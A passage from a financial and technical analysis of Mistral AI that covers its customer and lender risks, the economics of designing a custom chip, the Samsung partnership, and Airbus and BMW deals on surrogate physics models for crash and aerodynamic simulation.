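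Reports also disagree about where Mistral's customers are. Mistral told a parliamentary hearing that France provided about 30 percent of its sales and Europe 75 percent, according to the Assemblée nationale. The Financial Times put Europe's share at just over half. On either figure, Mistral probably earns much of its income in euros, so the March loan carries currency risk.

### Customers with other ties to Mistral

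Mistral has more than 125 customers, but a few large contracts could soon dominate its computing income. If Microsoft pays $2 billion over five years, the $400 million a year would be about as much as Mistral's entire recurring revenue in February. Microsoft uses its own data centers, leases others and buys from several providers, so it could replace Mistral when the contract ends. Any loan for the Vera Rubin chips should therefore end before Microsoft's commitment does, unless other customers have signed up for the later years.

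Several of the buyers have also invested in Mistral. ASML led the company's €1.7 billion share sale in 2025, and Nvidia and Bpifrance took part, according to Caisse des Dépôts' *Mistral AI raises €1.7B to accelerate technological progress with AI* (2025). All three invested again in September 2026, according to FW.MEDIA's *Avec 3 milliards d'euros, MISTRAL change de métier* (2026).

| Organization | Supplier to Mistral | Shareholder | Customer for computing |
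|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | GPUs | Yes | Yes, on unknown terms |
| Microsoft | Cloud computing | Yes | Yes, for new capacity |
| ASML | None known | Yes | Yes, through advance units |
| Caisse des Dépôts | Indirectly, through two of the lenders | Indirectly, through Bpifrance | Yes, through advance units |

These ties can make demand look stronger than it is. Suppose Nvidia invests $100 million in Mistral, Mistral spends the money on Nvidia's chips, and Nvidia then pays $30 million to use them. Nvidia reports $100 million in sales and Mistral reports $30 million in revenue, but no outside customer has paid anything. This is often called circular finance. The figures are invented, and nobody has shown that Mistral's deals follow this pattern exactly.

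Computing capacity can still be valuable when its financing is circular. Mistral can use Nvidia's payments to repay a bank just as it can use any other customer's, and Nvidia may need the machines for real work. Shareholders also know the company better than most customers do. ASML, for example, might have bought computing from Mistral without owning any shares. Microsoft is also a shareholder, but its purchase is better evidence of outside demand than Nvidia's because Microsoft does not profit from selling the chips.

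The greater danger is that a general fall in demand for AI would hit these customers at the same time as Mistral. Nvidia, for example, would sell fewer chips and might rent less computing. Some analysts quoted by the Financial Times already warn that companies are building too much capacity. Regulators may also bring an antitrust case against Nvidia over the financing it offers to cloud companies that buy its chips, according to LeMagIT's *La menace d'un procès antitrust pèserait sur Nvidia* (2026). If Nvidia had to stop offering this financing, some of those companies could lose a source of money or a customer.

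Mistral needs customer contracts to borrow, loans to build data centers, and finished data centers to deliver the capacity it has sold in advance. A late grid connection could therefore delay customers' payments just as interest on the construction debt comes due.

A lender can test for these problems by recalculating a project's income without payments from Mistral's shareholders and suppliers, and then without payments for machines that do not exist yet. Based on public information about Bruyères-le-Châtel, this test would exclude Nvidia, Microsoft and all five August buyers, leaving no named customer for the 13,800 GB300s. Mistral may well have others, because it has been selling computing to outside customers since March. The banks would need to see those contracts and how much of the loan they cover.

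## Deciding whether to design a chip

The March loan provides about $60,000 for each GPU, and a large part of that is probably Nvidia's profit. Mistral could keep some of that money by designing its own processor, known as a custom chip or ASIC (application-specific integrated circuit). The design would cost hundreds of millions of dollars before any chip worked, so the decision depends mostly on how many chips Mistral could use.

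### What Mensch said about chips

Mensch told Arjun Kharpal in the CNBC interview that Mistral was not yet working on its own ASICs but was not ruling it out (Mensch, *Can Europe Build an AI Champion?*, 2026). He expected custom chips to lower the cost of producing tokens "to a meaningful extent". He said that owning the chips "may come" and that he thought it "should come at some point". At the time, Mistral relied on Nvidia, which he called a great partner.

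Mensch also said that Mistral was working with "a few chip designers" on custom ASICs. He was describing outside companies that try to make Mistral's models run on their own hardware, not a Mistral chip in development. He thought they did that work much better than Mistral would. Mistral's part was to make its software run on many kinds of chips.

Some reports went further than Mensch did. NDTV wrote in its opening summary that Mistral "plans to design its own computer chips", but its article describes only a plan to explore the possibility. NDTV also mentioned the March loan just before quoting Mensch on chips, which makes the two easy to confuse. DigitalToday, a Korean outlet, correctly wrote that Mistral was considering a chip, but turned Mensch's "may come" into a prediction that the time will come. *Mistral CEO on company's new direction*, from the Dutch outlet IO+, gave a second motive,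 less dependence on Nvidia, though Mensch's answer to Kharpal was mainly about cost.

Since May, Mistral has moved closer to Nvidia. Besides adding Vera Rubin GPUs, it announced in October that it would work with Nvidia on engineering software. Mistral has advertised for a hardware engineer at Bruyères-le-Châtel, but the job is to keep the existing cluster running. There is no public evidence that Mistral has a chip-design team, a design partner, a budget or a date for a chip.

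Work could be under way despite that silence. OpenAI and Broadcom, an American company that develops custom chips with its customers, had worked together for 18 months before they announced their partnership in October 2025, according to Maginative's *OpenAI and Broadcom to co-design custom AI chips*.

### How a custom chip makes tokens cheaper

To produce a token, the processors read every active parameter from memory and perform about two arithmetic operations with each. For Mistral Large 4, that is 49 gigabytes per token at one byte per parameter. A Blackwell Ultra GPU can read about 8,000 gigabytes a second, which would allow at most 163 tokens a second for a single user. Its arithmetic circuits could process about 51,000 tokens in the same time.

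Providers narrow this gap by serving many users at once, so that each reading of the parameters helps answer many requests. The circuits still spend much of their time waiting for data. Engineers who know which models a chip will run can give it more memory bandwidth and less arithmetic, or arrange the two to shorten the distance data travels. OpenAI did this with Jalapeño, its first custom chip, which it unveiled with Broadcom in June 2026. OpenAI (2026) says the design moves less data and comes closer to its theoretical peak speed in real use.

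Mistral has already used a chip that takes this idea much further. The American company Cerebras makes processors the size of a dinner plate and keeps a model's parameters in fast memory on the processor itself. In February 2025, Cerebras (2025) announced that it was running Flash Answers, a feature of Mistral's chatbot Le Chat, at over 1,100 tokens a second. The feature used Mistral Large 2, which has 123 billion parameters. At one byte per parameter, that speed requires reading 135,000 gigabytes a second, about 17 times what a Blackwell Ultra GPU can read, unless the software produces several tokens each time it reads the parameters.

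Cerebras has since run a much larger model, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, at 981 tokens a second. That was 6.7 times the speed of the next-fastest provider using GPUs, according to VentureBeat. Neither result shows that the tokens were cheaper. A chip can generate tokens quickly for one user and still cost more per token than a GPU that serves hundreds of users slowly.

Lower-precision arithmetic also saves space on the chip. A circuit that multiplies 8-bit numbers takes up about a quarter of the area of a 16-bit one, and models lose little quality at 8 bits if engineers prepare them well. A custom chip can also leave out circuits for scientific simulation. But Nvidia has made some of the same changes, including a sharp cut to high-precision arithmetic in Blackwell Ultra, so this advantage is shrinking.

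The extra output from more power-efficient chips would be worth much more to Mistral than the savings on electricity. Halving the 11 cents an hour that it costs to power and cool a GB300 would save about $2,400 over five years, or 4 percent of the GPU's cost. The Bruyères-le-Châtel data center has 44 MW, and chips that did the same work with half the power would let Mistral produce about twice as many tokens there. According to Jon Peddie Research, OpenAI judges chips by tokens per megawatt because it is limited by power rather than by money or floor space.

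The last saving is the supplier's margin. AI News (2026) gives an estimate of 75 percent for Nvidia's margin on high-end processors, which would mean that a processor sold for $100 costs Nvidia $25. Mistral would save less than the other $75, because it would have to pay a design partner, a manufacturer and a memory supplier, each with its own profit margin. As a small customer, it would probably also pay higher prices than Nvidia does.

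### What Mistral would give up

Engineers have to finalize a chip's design years before it enters service, and models may change a great deal in the meantime. When Meta presented its latest chips in 2026, it acknowledged that "AI models are evolving faster than traditional chip development cycles", according to Constellation Research's *Meta launches new set of AI chips*.

A chip designed closely around Mistral Large 2 would have had plenty of bandwidth for Large 4 but far too little memory. Large 2, which Mistral was still using in early 2025, was a dense model that used all 123 billion parameters for every token. Large 4, from October 2026, has eight times as many parameters but uses only 49 billion for each token. It therefore needs eight times as much memory, but the chip has to read less than half as much data per token.

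Jalapeño suggests that a custom chip can be more flexible than this. The research firm SemiAnalysis tested it and called it a general inference chip, rejecting the widespread claim that it is specialized for OpenAI's models. It also runs DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K2.5. A Mistral chip could aim for the same flexibility, but then more of its savings would have to come from good engineering and not paying Nvidia's margin, and less from tailoring the chip to Mistral's models.

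The greater loss from leaving Nvidia may be its software. Developers write most AI programs for CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, and new techniques usually work on Nvidia's chips first. Mistral would have to write and maintain its own version of this software. It would also have to keep supporting Nvidia's chips, because most of its customers run its open-weight models on their own machines.

A custom chip would also be harder to rent out. Mensch told CNBC that Mistral rents GPUs directly to AI labs and to customers with their own research teams. These customers have software that works on Nvidia's chips, and few of them would rewrite it for a chip that only one company offers. For the same reason, banks would value the chips less as collateral. If Mistral defaulted in 2028, its banks could look for another operator or buyer for the GB300s, but custom chips would be worth little without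 Mistral's engineers.

### Five companies that went first

All five companies in the table still use Nvidia's chips. Tech Brew (2026) gives the starting dates for the first four. The Next Web's *Anthropic is exploring building its own AI chips* (2026) gives the 2026 status of Google's chips, and Axios' *OpenAI fires up "Jalapeño," its first homegrown AI chip* (2026) gives the 2026 status of OpenAI's.

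| Company | Start | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Google | More than ten years ago | Signed a deal to supply Anthropic with 3,500 MW of computing on its TPU chips from 2027 |
| Amazon | 2020 | Supplies its chips to Anthropic, which uses them to develop and run Claude |
| Microsoft | 2023 | Uses its own chips alongside Nvidia's |
| Meta | 2023 | Has deployed or scheduled four new chips for 2026 and 2027 |
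| OpenAI | Announced in October 2025 | Tested samples in June and planned first use by the end of the year |

Google, Amazon and Microsoft run some of the world's largest cloud businesses, so they can use their chips in their own products and rent them to others. Mistral Compute is far too small to put as many chips to use. Even Microsoft plans to use another company's design, Jalapeño, and is expected to buy 40 percent of those chips, according to The Decoder.

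Meta has had the most public failures. Dataconomy reports that it abandoned an early inference chip that did badly in small-scale tests and in 2022 ordered billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia GPUs instead. It later used a different inference chip for Facebook and Instagram. In early 2026 it cancelled Olympus, its most advanced training chip. SemiAnalysis blames a design that was too ambitious and software that was far from ready.

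Olympus was meant to use technology from Rivos, a chip startup that Meta had bought. According to SemiAnalysis, managers of Meta's existing chip teams then pulled Rivos's engineers into their own projects until little of the startup was left. Mistral could afford to buy a small chip company, but Meta's experience suggests that building a team would still be difficult.

Weeks after the reports about Olympus, Meta announced the four new chips, with more emphasis on inference, and it had also signed supply deals with Nvidia and AMD, according to Sherwood News. A company of Meta's size can absorb a cancelled chip and keep buying from others, but a single cancellation could cost Mistral most of a year's revenue.

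OpenAI has had better first results with its chip, Jalapeño. In August, it published measurements from InferenceX, SemiAnalysis' public test of inference hardware, showing that Jalapeño produced more tokens per kilowatt and responded faster than the commercial systems in the comparison. SemiAnalysis, which ran the test with OpenAI's engineers in the lab, also found that Jalapeño was well ahead of every other chip in tokens per megawatt. These results are good evidence that a first custom chip can beat Nvidia's on efficiency. They don't show the cost per token, which also depends on what OpenAI pays for the chips. A few samples in a lab are also easier to run than thousands of chips in a data center.

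OpenAI could also save far more. AI News puts the cost of running ChatGPT's servers in 2025 at $8.4 billion. If a custom chip halved a bill of that size, OpenAI would recover $500 million in about six weeks.

### From an idea to a working chip

Designing an advanced AI chip costs roughly half a billion dollars, according to industry sources quoted in *Anthropic weighs building it own AI chips, sources say* (Cherney and Seetharaman, 2026). The money pays for skilled engineers and for making sure the manufacturing process produces no defects. Companies rarely publish the cost of each step, but OpenAI's project gives a good idea of the order of the steps and how long they take.

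1. The company chooses a workload. Inference is the usual choice for a first chip because it is more predictable than training. Mistral would have to forecast which models its customers will be using in 2029 and later.

2. Engineers set the architecture, which means dividing the chip's area and power among arithmetic, memory and networking. OpenAI took nine months from the initial design to tape-out, the point at which a company sends the finished design to the manufacturer. It had begun working with Broadcom in about April 2024, though, so the nine months leave out much of the preparation.

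3. A design partner turns the architecture into a layout that a factory can produce. Broadcom did this for OpenAI and supplied networking technology. Celestica, an electronics manufacturer, worked on the circuit boards and racks.

4. The company secures memory. Jalapeño uses HBM4, the latest generation of the fast memory that chipmakers stack beside a processor. In September 2025, Tom's Hardware reported that SK Hynix and Samsung were giving their existing customers priority for such memory. Mensch also complained to CNBC that there was not enough memory or chips to meet demand.

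5. The company books a place at a factory. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes Jalapeño on its 3-nanometer process, according to TechInsights' *OpenAI Jalapeño*. Tom's Hardware reported that TSMC was also short of capacity for packaging, the step that joins processor and memory, and that Nvidia and AMD had taken much of what was available. A new customer may therefore have a finished design and nowhere to make it.

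6. The first samples go through tests. OpenAI's were running at their intended speed and power by June 2026. If engineers find a serious fault, they have to correct the design and wait for new samples, which usually takes months.

7. Programmers write the software that runs models on the chip. They can start on simulations before the samples arrive, and have to continue for as long as the chip is in use.

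8. The company installs the chips in data centers. Broadcom expected the first Jalapeño chips to be in commercial use by the end of 2026, while OpenAI expected large volumes only in 2027, Axios reports.

The period from April 2024 to the end of 2026 is about 32 months. If Mistral started in January 2027 and kept the same schedule, its first chips would enter service around September 2029, with large volumes in 2030. The machines bought with the March loan would by then be more than three years old. A Mistral chip could not help repay that loan, but it would arrive at about the same time as the 1,000 MW of capacity that Mistral hopes to have by 2030.

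Mistral might be faster, because AI now does part of the design work. OpenAI used its own models to speed up some of the design and optimization of its Jalapeño chip, and models have improved since. But better models cannot shorten the wait for memory or factory capacity, and Mistral, as a small new customer, would have little influence with those suppliers.

### How many chips would cover the cost

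The basic rule is simple:

Chips needed = fixed cost ÷ saving per chip

Suppose the design costs $500 million and each chip saves $15,000 compared with the $60,000 GPU it replaces. Mistral would then need about 33,000 chips to recover the cost, 2.4 times the 13,800 GPUs covered by the March loan. If it made only 13,800 chips, the design alone would add $36,000 to the cost of each. OpenAI plans to have 10,000 MW of its chips by 2029, which would be about 5 million chips if each used as much power as a GB300. Spread over that many, a $500 million design would add about $100 per chip.

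The $15,000 saving is an assumption, and published estimates suggest it could be larger. Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, has said that Jalapeño costs roughly 50 percent less than standard GPUs, according to TechSpot, which would save $30,000 on a $60,000 GPU. Tan earns money when companies order custom chips, so his estimate is probably optimistic. If Mistral could avoid a 75 percent margin on the whole $60,000, it would save $45,000, which is best treated as an upper limit.

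The fixed cost could be higher too. The right-hand column below doubles it to $1 billion, to allow for a failed first design or for software that costs as much as the hardware. The figures in brackets compare the result with the 13,800 GPUs financed by the loan.

| Saving per chip | Chips needed at $500 million | Chips needed at $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| $7,500 | 67,000 (4.8 times) | 133,000 (9.7 times) |
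| $15,000 | 33,000 (2.4 times) | 67,000 (4.8 times) |
| $30,000 | 17,000 (1.2 times) | 33,000 (2.4 times) |
| $45,000 | 11,000 (0.8 times) | 22,000 (1.6 times) |

Including storage and networking, 33,000 chips like the GB300 would draw about 70 MW. That is over a third of Mistral's target for the end of 2027 and about 7 percent of the 1,000 MW it plans for 2030. A Mistral chip could therefore pay for itself if the company built most of what it has planned. But only the machines that produce tokens count, not those Mistral uses for training or rents to customers who want Nvidia's software.

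The rule also leaves out three things that mostly work against a custom chip.

Nvidia will keep improving its products, so Mistral would have to compare its design with the GPU it could buy in 2029, whose price and speed nobody outside Nvidia knows yet. For example, if a Mistral chip matched a GB300 and cost $30,000, but Nvidia by 2029 sold a $60,000 GPU that did twice as much work, Mistral would save nothing, because the same work would cost $30,000 on either chip.

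Mistral would also spend the money years before it saved any. At 8 percent interest, $500 million spent at the start grows to $630 million in three years, which raises the number of chips needed to break even from 33,000 to 42,000. In practice Mistral would spend the money gradually, so the effect would be somewhat smaller.

Finally, the project could fail. If *p* is the chance of success, the number of chips Mistral must expect to use becomes:

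Chips needed = fixed cost ÷ (*p* × saving per chip)

With even odds, the requirement in the first example doubles to 67,000. Mistral could reduce this risk by stopping before it had spent the full amount if the architecture or the first samples were disappointing.

All these chips would have to come from one generation, because a successor would need another design and another large payment. $500 million is also a lot for Mistral to risk on a single project. It is about a seventh of what the company raised in September and over three quarters of its likely revenue for 2026. Anthropic was still only exploring its own chip in April, when its annualized revenue had passed $30 billion, about 75 times Mistral's recurring revenue in February. *Anthropic in Talks With Samsung to Manufacture Custom AI Chip*, published by The Information, suggests that Anthropic has since gone further.

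### Cheaper ways to save

Mistral could buy accelerators from companies other than Nvidia. Anthropic has grown very quickly using chips designed by Google and Amazon, and its deal with Google and Broadcom gives it access to a custom chip whose design costs Google has already spread over many users. Mistral's work with Cerebras shows that it can run at least some of its models on unusual hardware. Mistral would still have to adapt its software for each new chip, but it could start with a small order and stop if the results were poor. Renting some of Google's chips would cost even less to try, though it would bring back the dependence on American cloud companies that Mistral's European customers want to avoid.

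Mistral's second option is to adapt a chip designer's existing product. It could ask for more memory, a different arithmetic format or faster links between chips. The designer would pay most of the cost and sell the result to other customers too. This is close to what Mensch described in May, and it would let Mistral use its knowledge of how models behave without hiring a full chip team. If, hypothetically, the changes cost Mistral $50 million and saved $5,000 per chip, it would break even at 10,000 chips, fewer than it bought with the March loan. The main risk is that a small chip company might fail and leave Mistral without a supplier.

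Mistral could also use the prospect of its own chip to bargain with Nvidia. A 10 percent discount would save $6,000 on a $60,000 GPU and need no design work at all. It would also make a custom chip harder to justify, because the chip would then have to beat the lower price:

Chips needed = fixed cost ÷ (saving per chip − discount)

If the $500 million and $15,000 figures stay the same, the requirement rises from 33,000 chips to 56,000. Nvidia has little reason to offer such a discount while it can sell every GPU it makes, and Mistral's threat to leave would not be very convincing until it had a design team. But planning a chip need not damage Mistral's relationship with Nvidia. Tom's Hardware notes that Nvidia agreed to support OpenAI's next data centers even though OpenAI clearly intended to use its own chips.

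At its present size, Mistral seems better off testing other makers' chips, and perhaps adapting one, than designing its own. A full design would make sense if Mistral could count on using well over 33,000 chips of one generation for inference alone, with customers already committed to buying the tokens. If Mistral announces that it has started a full design, lenders should treat the project as a new risk and ask whether the money comes from shareholders or from the income that repays the banks.

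### The Samsung partnership

On 9 September 2026 Samsung, which had just led Mistral's share sale, announced a partnership with the company. Samsung makes memory, designs processors and manufactures chips for other companies, so it could supply much of what a Mistral chip would need. Mensch had visited Samsung's chip campus at Hwaseong in the spring for talks about AI memory, according to PhoneArena. Some readers understandably connected the partnership with his remarks in May.

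Under its agreement with Mistral, Samsung will use Mistral's models, including Mistral Large, in its own chip business (Samsung, 2026). The models are supposed to help engineers find defects and adjust factory equipment, which should raise the share of chips that work. Samsung will run them on its own premises so that its designs and production data do not leave the company. The announcement does not mention a chip for Mistral.

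Financial News' *Samsung Electronics, Mistral AI Form Strategic Partnership to Build Semiconductor-Specialized AI* (2026) reports that the two companies will develop a model for chip design and manufacturing. Samsung plans to introduce the technology in stages across its memory, processor and contract manufacturing businesses, and may later extend it to customers and partners.

Samsung's agreement with OpenAI, reported the same day, includes joint work on producing custom AI chips, according to *Samsung will make custom AI chips for OpenAI* (Shaik, 2026). If Samsung had also agreed to make a chip for Mistral, both companies would have had good reason to announce it.

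The partnership could still help Mistral design a chip. Mistral's engineers will learn how a large manufacturer works, and a model that is good at chip design could shorten its own chip project, as OpenAI's models did with Jalapeño. Samsung also describes its stake in Mistral as support for long-term technical collaboration, so their work together could later expand. For now, Samsung is a customer for Mistral's software and has not published what it will pay.

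## Selling AI to aircraft and car makers

Airbus and BMW both announced agreements with Mistral on 28 May 2026 to use its AI for engineering. Neither announcement mentioned the March loan or Bruyères-le-Châtel. The agreements matter to lenders because they could bring Mistral revenue for years, but much of the work may never run on the GPUs that the banks financed.

### What the two companies agreed

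Airbus is buying licenses for all of Mistral's products. Airbus (2026) says it can run the models on its own premises, in "trusted clouds" or wherever suits it and its customers. It also gets access to Mistral's leading researchers and some influence over its product plans. Airbus did not give the length of the agreement, but Quartz (2026) and AFP's *Mistral says would not interfere if its AI is used* (2026) report five years.

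Airbus listed four potential areas of work, some of which had already begun:

- writing technical documents for aircraft and helicopters automatically;
- speeding up design with AI-based simulation, and helping engineers during development, testing and certification;
- running models on board aircraft and spacecraft, for example to recognize objects;
- military work, including cyber investigations and help with programming.

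Quartz describes on-board use as something the licenses allow, but Airbus wrote only that it was exploring the idea.

The BMW agreement is narrower. BMW runs thousands of virtual crash tests a week and has kept more than a petabyte (a million gigabytes) of results. According to Fischer in *BMW Group and Mistral AI advance AI in crash simulation*, BMW wants to use these results to train what it calls a Large Industry Model, an AI system that learns from one industry's engineering data. If the model works for crashes, BMW hopes to build more for other parts of vehicle development.

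BMW's first model from Mistral may interpret crash simulations that the company still runs in the conventional way. Mistral describes the project as building reasoning models that work with engineering data. In July, BMW Group (2026) described a "copilot" that helps engineers analyze virtual crash tests, for instance by finding where a structure absorbs energy. When Mistral introduced its physics models on 27 May, it named ASML, Airbus, Safran and Siemens Energy as partners, but not BMW. The Next Web's *Mistral launches Industrial Engineering AI with Airbus, BMW and EDF*, however, presents BMW as a launch customer for software that replaces slow physics simulations with fast predictions.

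Quartz reports that neither company disclosed the financial terms. Mistral has not given a revenue target for its industrial products, so a lender cannot yet value the agreements.

### How a surrogate model works

To predict how air flows around a wing or how a car crumples, engineers divide the object or the air around it into millions of small cells and calculate what happens in each one. This takes hours to weeks per design, according to Mistral AI's *Introducing physics AI at Mistral* (2026), so engineers often test only a few. A surrogate model is a neural network trained on the results of these simulations that predicts the result for a new design in seconds.

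Cenzato, Karch and colleagues (2026), in *Ground-Wing*, built surrogates for the front wing of a race car. The team came from BMW, Nvidia and RWTH Aachen University, and did not present its work as part of the Mistral agreement. But one of the six networks it tested, AB-UPT, comes from the researchers behind Emmi AI, the Austrian company that Mistral bought in May. The procedure had these steps:

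1. Engineers simulate many designs in the conventional way. The team created 194 wings and placed them at up to four heights above the ground, for a total of 770 simulations. Each took about 560 seconds on 320 processor cores, or five days for the whole set.

2. They set some designs aside for testing. For its main test, the team trained the networks on 138 wings and tested them on 18 others. It kept all the simulations of one wing in the same group, because a network could otherwise do well by recognizing a shape it had already seen.

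3. The network learns to predict the air's pressure and friction at each point on the surface, with the simulation results as the correct answers.

4. Engineers enter a new shape, and the network predicts the values on its surface. Software then adds them up to get the total force:

F = ∮ (−(p − p∞) n + τ) dS

Here p is the pressure on the surface, p∞ is the pressure of the undisturbed air, n points straight out of the surface, and τ is the friction per unit area. The part of F along the airflow is drag, and the vertical part is lift (or downforce, on a race car).

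5. Engineers run the full simulation on the most promising designs to check the predictions. They can add these results to the training data.

A surrogate saves computing only if engineers want to try many designs. Suppose they need 770 simulations for training and 50 for checks. If they explore 5,000 designs, they run 820 full simulations instead of 5,000, a saving of 84 percent. If they explore only 500, simulating them all takes less computing. A company with a large archive can skip many of the training simulations, which makes BMW's petabyte of old results valuable.

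### Emmi AI's speed and accuracy

Emmi began in December 2024 as a spin-off from Johannes Kepler University Linz and the AI company NXAI. Its team of more than 30 researchers and engineers joined Mistral, according to Mistral AI's *Emmi joins Mistral to accelerate the AI-native industry* (2026). The companies did not publish the price. French Tech Journal's *Mistral AI Buys Vienna's Emmi AI* cites unnamed sources who put it at close to €300 million in cash and shares, which would be nearly €10 million per team member.

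AB-UPT is a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. A standard transformer compares every point with every other point, which takes 9 trillion comparisons for a surface with 3 million points. AB-UPT compares each point with only a few thousand "anchor" points. With 8,000 anchors, it needs 24 billion comparisons, about 375 times fewer.

Alkin, Kurle and colleagues (2025), in *AB-UPT for Automotive and Aerospace Applications*, report Emmi's own results for 1,698 simulations of an aircraft body with wings:

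- In the worst test case, the predicted lift and drag were within 2 percent of the simulation.
- Predicting all 3 million surface points took 8.4 seconds. With a simpler mesh of 200,000 points, taken directly from the design file, it took 0.6 seconds.
- Training took about 25 hours on a single Nvidia H100.
- At the higher of two flight speeds, the network still predicted lift well after training on only 56 simulations.

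The 2 percent figure applies to the slower, more detailed prediction. It also measures agreement with a simulation, which has errors of its own.

Other researchers have since found similar accuracy. *CarBench* (2025), a comparison of networks for car aerodynamics, re-evaluated AB-UPT and confirmed its reported performance. Cenzato's results are more convincing because AB-UPT came first even though three of the six networks compared were Nvidia's and several of the researchers worked for Nvidia. The table shows AB-UPT's average errors beside those of GeoTransolver, the best of Nvidia's three.

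| Test wings | AB-UPT, lift | AB-UPT, drag | GeoTransolver, lift | GeoTransolver, drag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar to the training wings | 0.85% | 0.89% | 2.33% | 3.15% |
| Half with extremely high or low drag | 2.82% | 1.92% | 7.89% | 6.44% |
| New cross-sections | 1.56% | 4.51% | 4.70% | 18.98% |

Designers often care less about exact values than about which of two wings is better. On wings similar to the training set, AB-UPT correctly predicted whether lift would rise or fall in 99 percent of comparisons, and it estimated the size of the change to within 10 percent in 82 percent of them. This accuracy is good enough to discard poor designs quickly, but an engineer looking for a very small improvement still needs the full simulation.

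### Where surrogates fail

AB-UPT's drag error was five times as large on new cross-sections as on familiar ones, even though the test was fairly easy. Of the 15 new cross-sections, 13 were averages of two existing shapes. The team also chose wings and heights at which the air flows smoothly, so the results don't show how the networks handle a stalled wing. A manufacturer with a radically new design should expect larger errors than those in the table.

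The input format can also affect a model's accuracy. Conventional solvers refine the mesh by adding points where the flow changes sharply, so engineers don't have the refined mesh until they run the simulation. When Emmi's researchers gave their wing model a plain mesh instead, it became much less accurate. They fixed this by training the model on plain meshes.

More varied training data helps networks handle new designs. In *SuperWing*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025) trained networks on 4,239 different wings. The networks then did well on standard test wings from NASA and the German aerospace center DLR without further training. "Unseen" designs can therefore vary widely in difficulty, so a buyer has to ask how different the test designs were from the training data.

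Crashes are harder to predict than smooth airflow because metal buckles, parts hit each other and small early differences can change what happens later. In *CarCrashNet*, Elrefaie, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) simulated 825 frontal crashes of three complete vehicles. Their best neural network typically misplaced points on the vehicle by 22 millimeters for a Toyota Yaris and 62 millimeters for a Chevrolet Silverado pickup, or 9 and 17 percent of the distance the points moved. The Silverado network was trained on far fewer simulations, which may explain part of the gap. The researchers varied only the speed and the thickness of some parts, so they did not test whether a network could predict the crash of a new car design.

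An average error can also hide the most dangerous mistakes. Much of a car hardly deforms in a frontal crash, and accurate predictions for those parts can offset a bad one near the driver's legs. *Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates* (2026) describes a bumper model that became less accurate late in the crash and gave engineers no warning. One remedy is to train several networks and treat disagreement between them as a sign of uncertainty.

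Some results are more encouraging. *High-Fidelity Industrial Crash Dynamics Prediction via Geometry-Aware Operator Learning* (2026) reports accurate predictions for complete vehicles, including acceleration at points that matter for occupants. *Crash Assessment via Mesh-Based Graph Neural Networks and Physics-Aware Attention* (2026) reports that predicting a side impact with a pole takes seconds instead of hours.

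Mensch has gone further, saying that the companies Mistral had acquired could make simulations a hundred times cheaper and "much more accurate, because they use real data", IO+ reported. The cost saving is plausible. The accuracy claim depends on the real data, because a network trained only on simulations also learns their errors. In Elrefaie and colleagues' simulations, for example, the Yaris's peak force against the wall was about 15 percent higher than in physical tests. A surrogate would need measurements from real crashes to correct that error.

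### What safety approval still requires

Before a carmaker can sell a new model, it has to prove to regulators that it is safe. Germany's vehicle authority, the KBA, now accepts BMW's simulations in place of certain physical crash tests, according to BMW Group's *Hybrid homologation of the future* (2026). Before the KBA accepted the method, the inspection company TÜV SÜD audited it, and BMW spent about twenty years comparing its simulations with real crashes.

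The KBA's decision concerns conventional simulation. One simulated crash test can take around 30 hours on 300 processors, and BMW ran about 90,000 simulations for its latest 7 Series. A surrogate network could reduce that number during development. To use one as proof of safety, BMW would have to persuade the authorities that it was reliable, even for cars absent from its training data. It is simpler to choose a design with the surrogate and prove its safety with an approved simulation or a physical test.

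Euro NCAP, which rates cars for consumers but does not approve them for sale, also requires manufacturers to compare their virtual tests with measurements from physical ones.

Aircraft makers need approval for an aircraft's whole design, including its onboard software. Airbus expects Mistral's AI to support its engineers during certification, which could mean finding requirements or drafting documents. Either task would be much easier than getting a regulator to accept a neural network's prediction as evidence, or to approve a model that helps fly the aircraft.

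### Language models and agents

Mistral stresses that its physics models are not language models trained on simulation data. The two kinds of model have different designs and uses, and Mistral wants to sell them together.

Suppose an engineer asks for a lighter bracket that carries the same load. A language model turns the request into limits on size, material and stress. An agent (a program that uses the language model to plan and operate other software) then generates thousands of shapes in the company's design program and sends them to a surrogate. The agent discards the weak shapes and runs a full simulation on the best few. The language model drafts a report, and the engineer checks the results and chooses a design.

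The surrogate gives the agent quick feedback. Mensch told an industry conference that AI had improved fast at programming because software can test new code every few minutes, but in fields such as chemical engineering and chipmaking, people have to wait for measurements and repeat experiments. A surrogate can shorten the wait in design work, though someone still has to test the finished part.

Agents can also make mistakes that are hard to notice. *Deploying Frontier Agentic Technology in MOOSEnger, a Multiphysics-Capable AI Assistant* (2026), from Texas A&M University and Idaho National Laboratory, describes an agent that looks up documentation, writes the input for a physics simulation and runs it. The researchers warn that a simulation can run successfully and still be physically wrong. An agent might, for example, anchor a simulated bracket at the wrong end and get a precise result for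 the wrong setup. The more simulations an agent runs, the more an engineer has to check, unless the company can automate some of the checks.

### Why the work may stay on company premises

A crash archive or a set of wing designs contains years of a manufacturer's knowledge, including ideas that failed and products not yet on sale. Competitors would learn a lot from these records, and possibly also from a model trained on them. Airbus must also protect military secrets. It will run Mistral's models for defense work on its own premises, and Quartz reports that some of this work will be done on networks with no outside connection.

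BMW would keep the archive in-house mainly to control who can see it. The size of the data is a smaller obstacle, since BMW could send a petabyte over a connection of 10 gigabits a second in a little over nine days.

Physics models also need very little computing power. If Mistral trained 1,000 models the size of Emmi's wing model in a year, at 25 GPU-hours each, it would use 25,000 GPU-hours. That is about 0.02 percent of the 120.9 million GPU-hours that the 13,800 GPUs at Bruyères-le-Châtel provide in a year. A manufacturer could do the training on a few machines of its own.

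BMW's reasoning model may need a large cluster, but BMW has not announced where it will train the model. Airbus could run less sensitive work in Mistral's data centers, because its agreement allows trusted clouds. Some of this work may therefore run at Bruyères-le-Châtel, but neither company has publicly committed to using the site.

The industrial agreements are therefore weak support for the March loan. License fees from Airbus would help Mistral as a company, but they are not rent for the GPUs, so a lender should leave them out when it calculates what the data center earns.

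### Defense customers and the limits on use

Defense provides 10 to 15 percent of Mistral's revenue, AFP reported in May. If that share held all year, defense would bring in roughly €56 million to €84 million of the estimated €560 million in revenue for 2026. Mistral has contracts with the armed forces of France, Singapore and Luxembourg, and works with Helsing, a German defense AI company.

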